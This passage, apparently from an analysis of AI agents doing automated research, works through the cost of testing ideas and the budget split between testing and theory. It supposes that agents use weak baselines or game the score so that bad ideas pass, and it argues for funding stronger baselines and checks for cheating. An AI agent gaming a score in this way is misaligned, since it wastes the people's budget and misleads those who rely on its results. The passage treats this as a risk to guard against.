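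The whole gain depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose the agents use weak baselines or find ways to game the score, so that 30% of bad ideas pass the initial test instead of 5%. Confirming the ideas that pass would then cost an average of $7,100 per idea tested. With $200,000 still reserved for theory, the group could test only 93 ideas and would confirm about 6.5 good ones, the same as when each test cost $5,000. The group would do better to spend $100,000 on stronger baselines and checks for cheating. If that brought the false-positive rate back to 5%, the group could confirm about 12 good ideas with the remaining $700,000.
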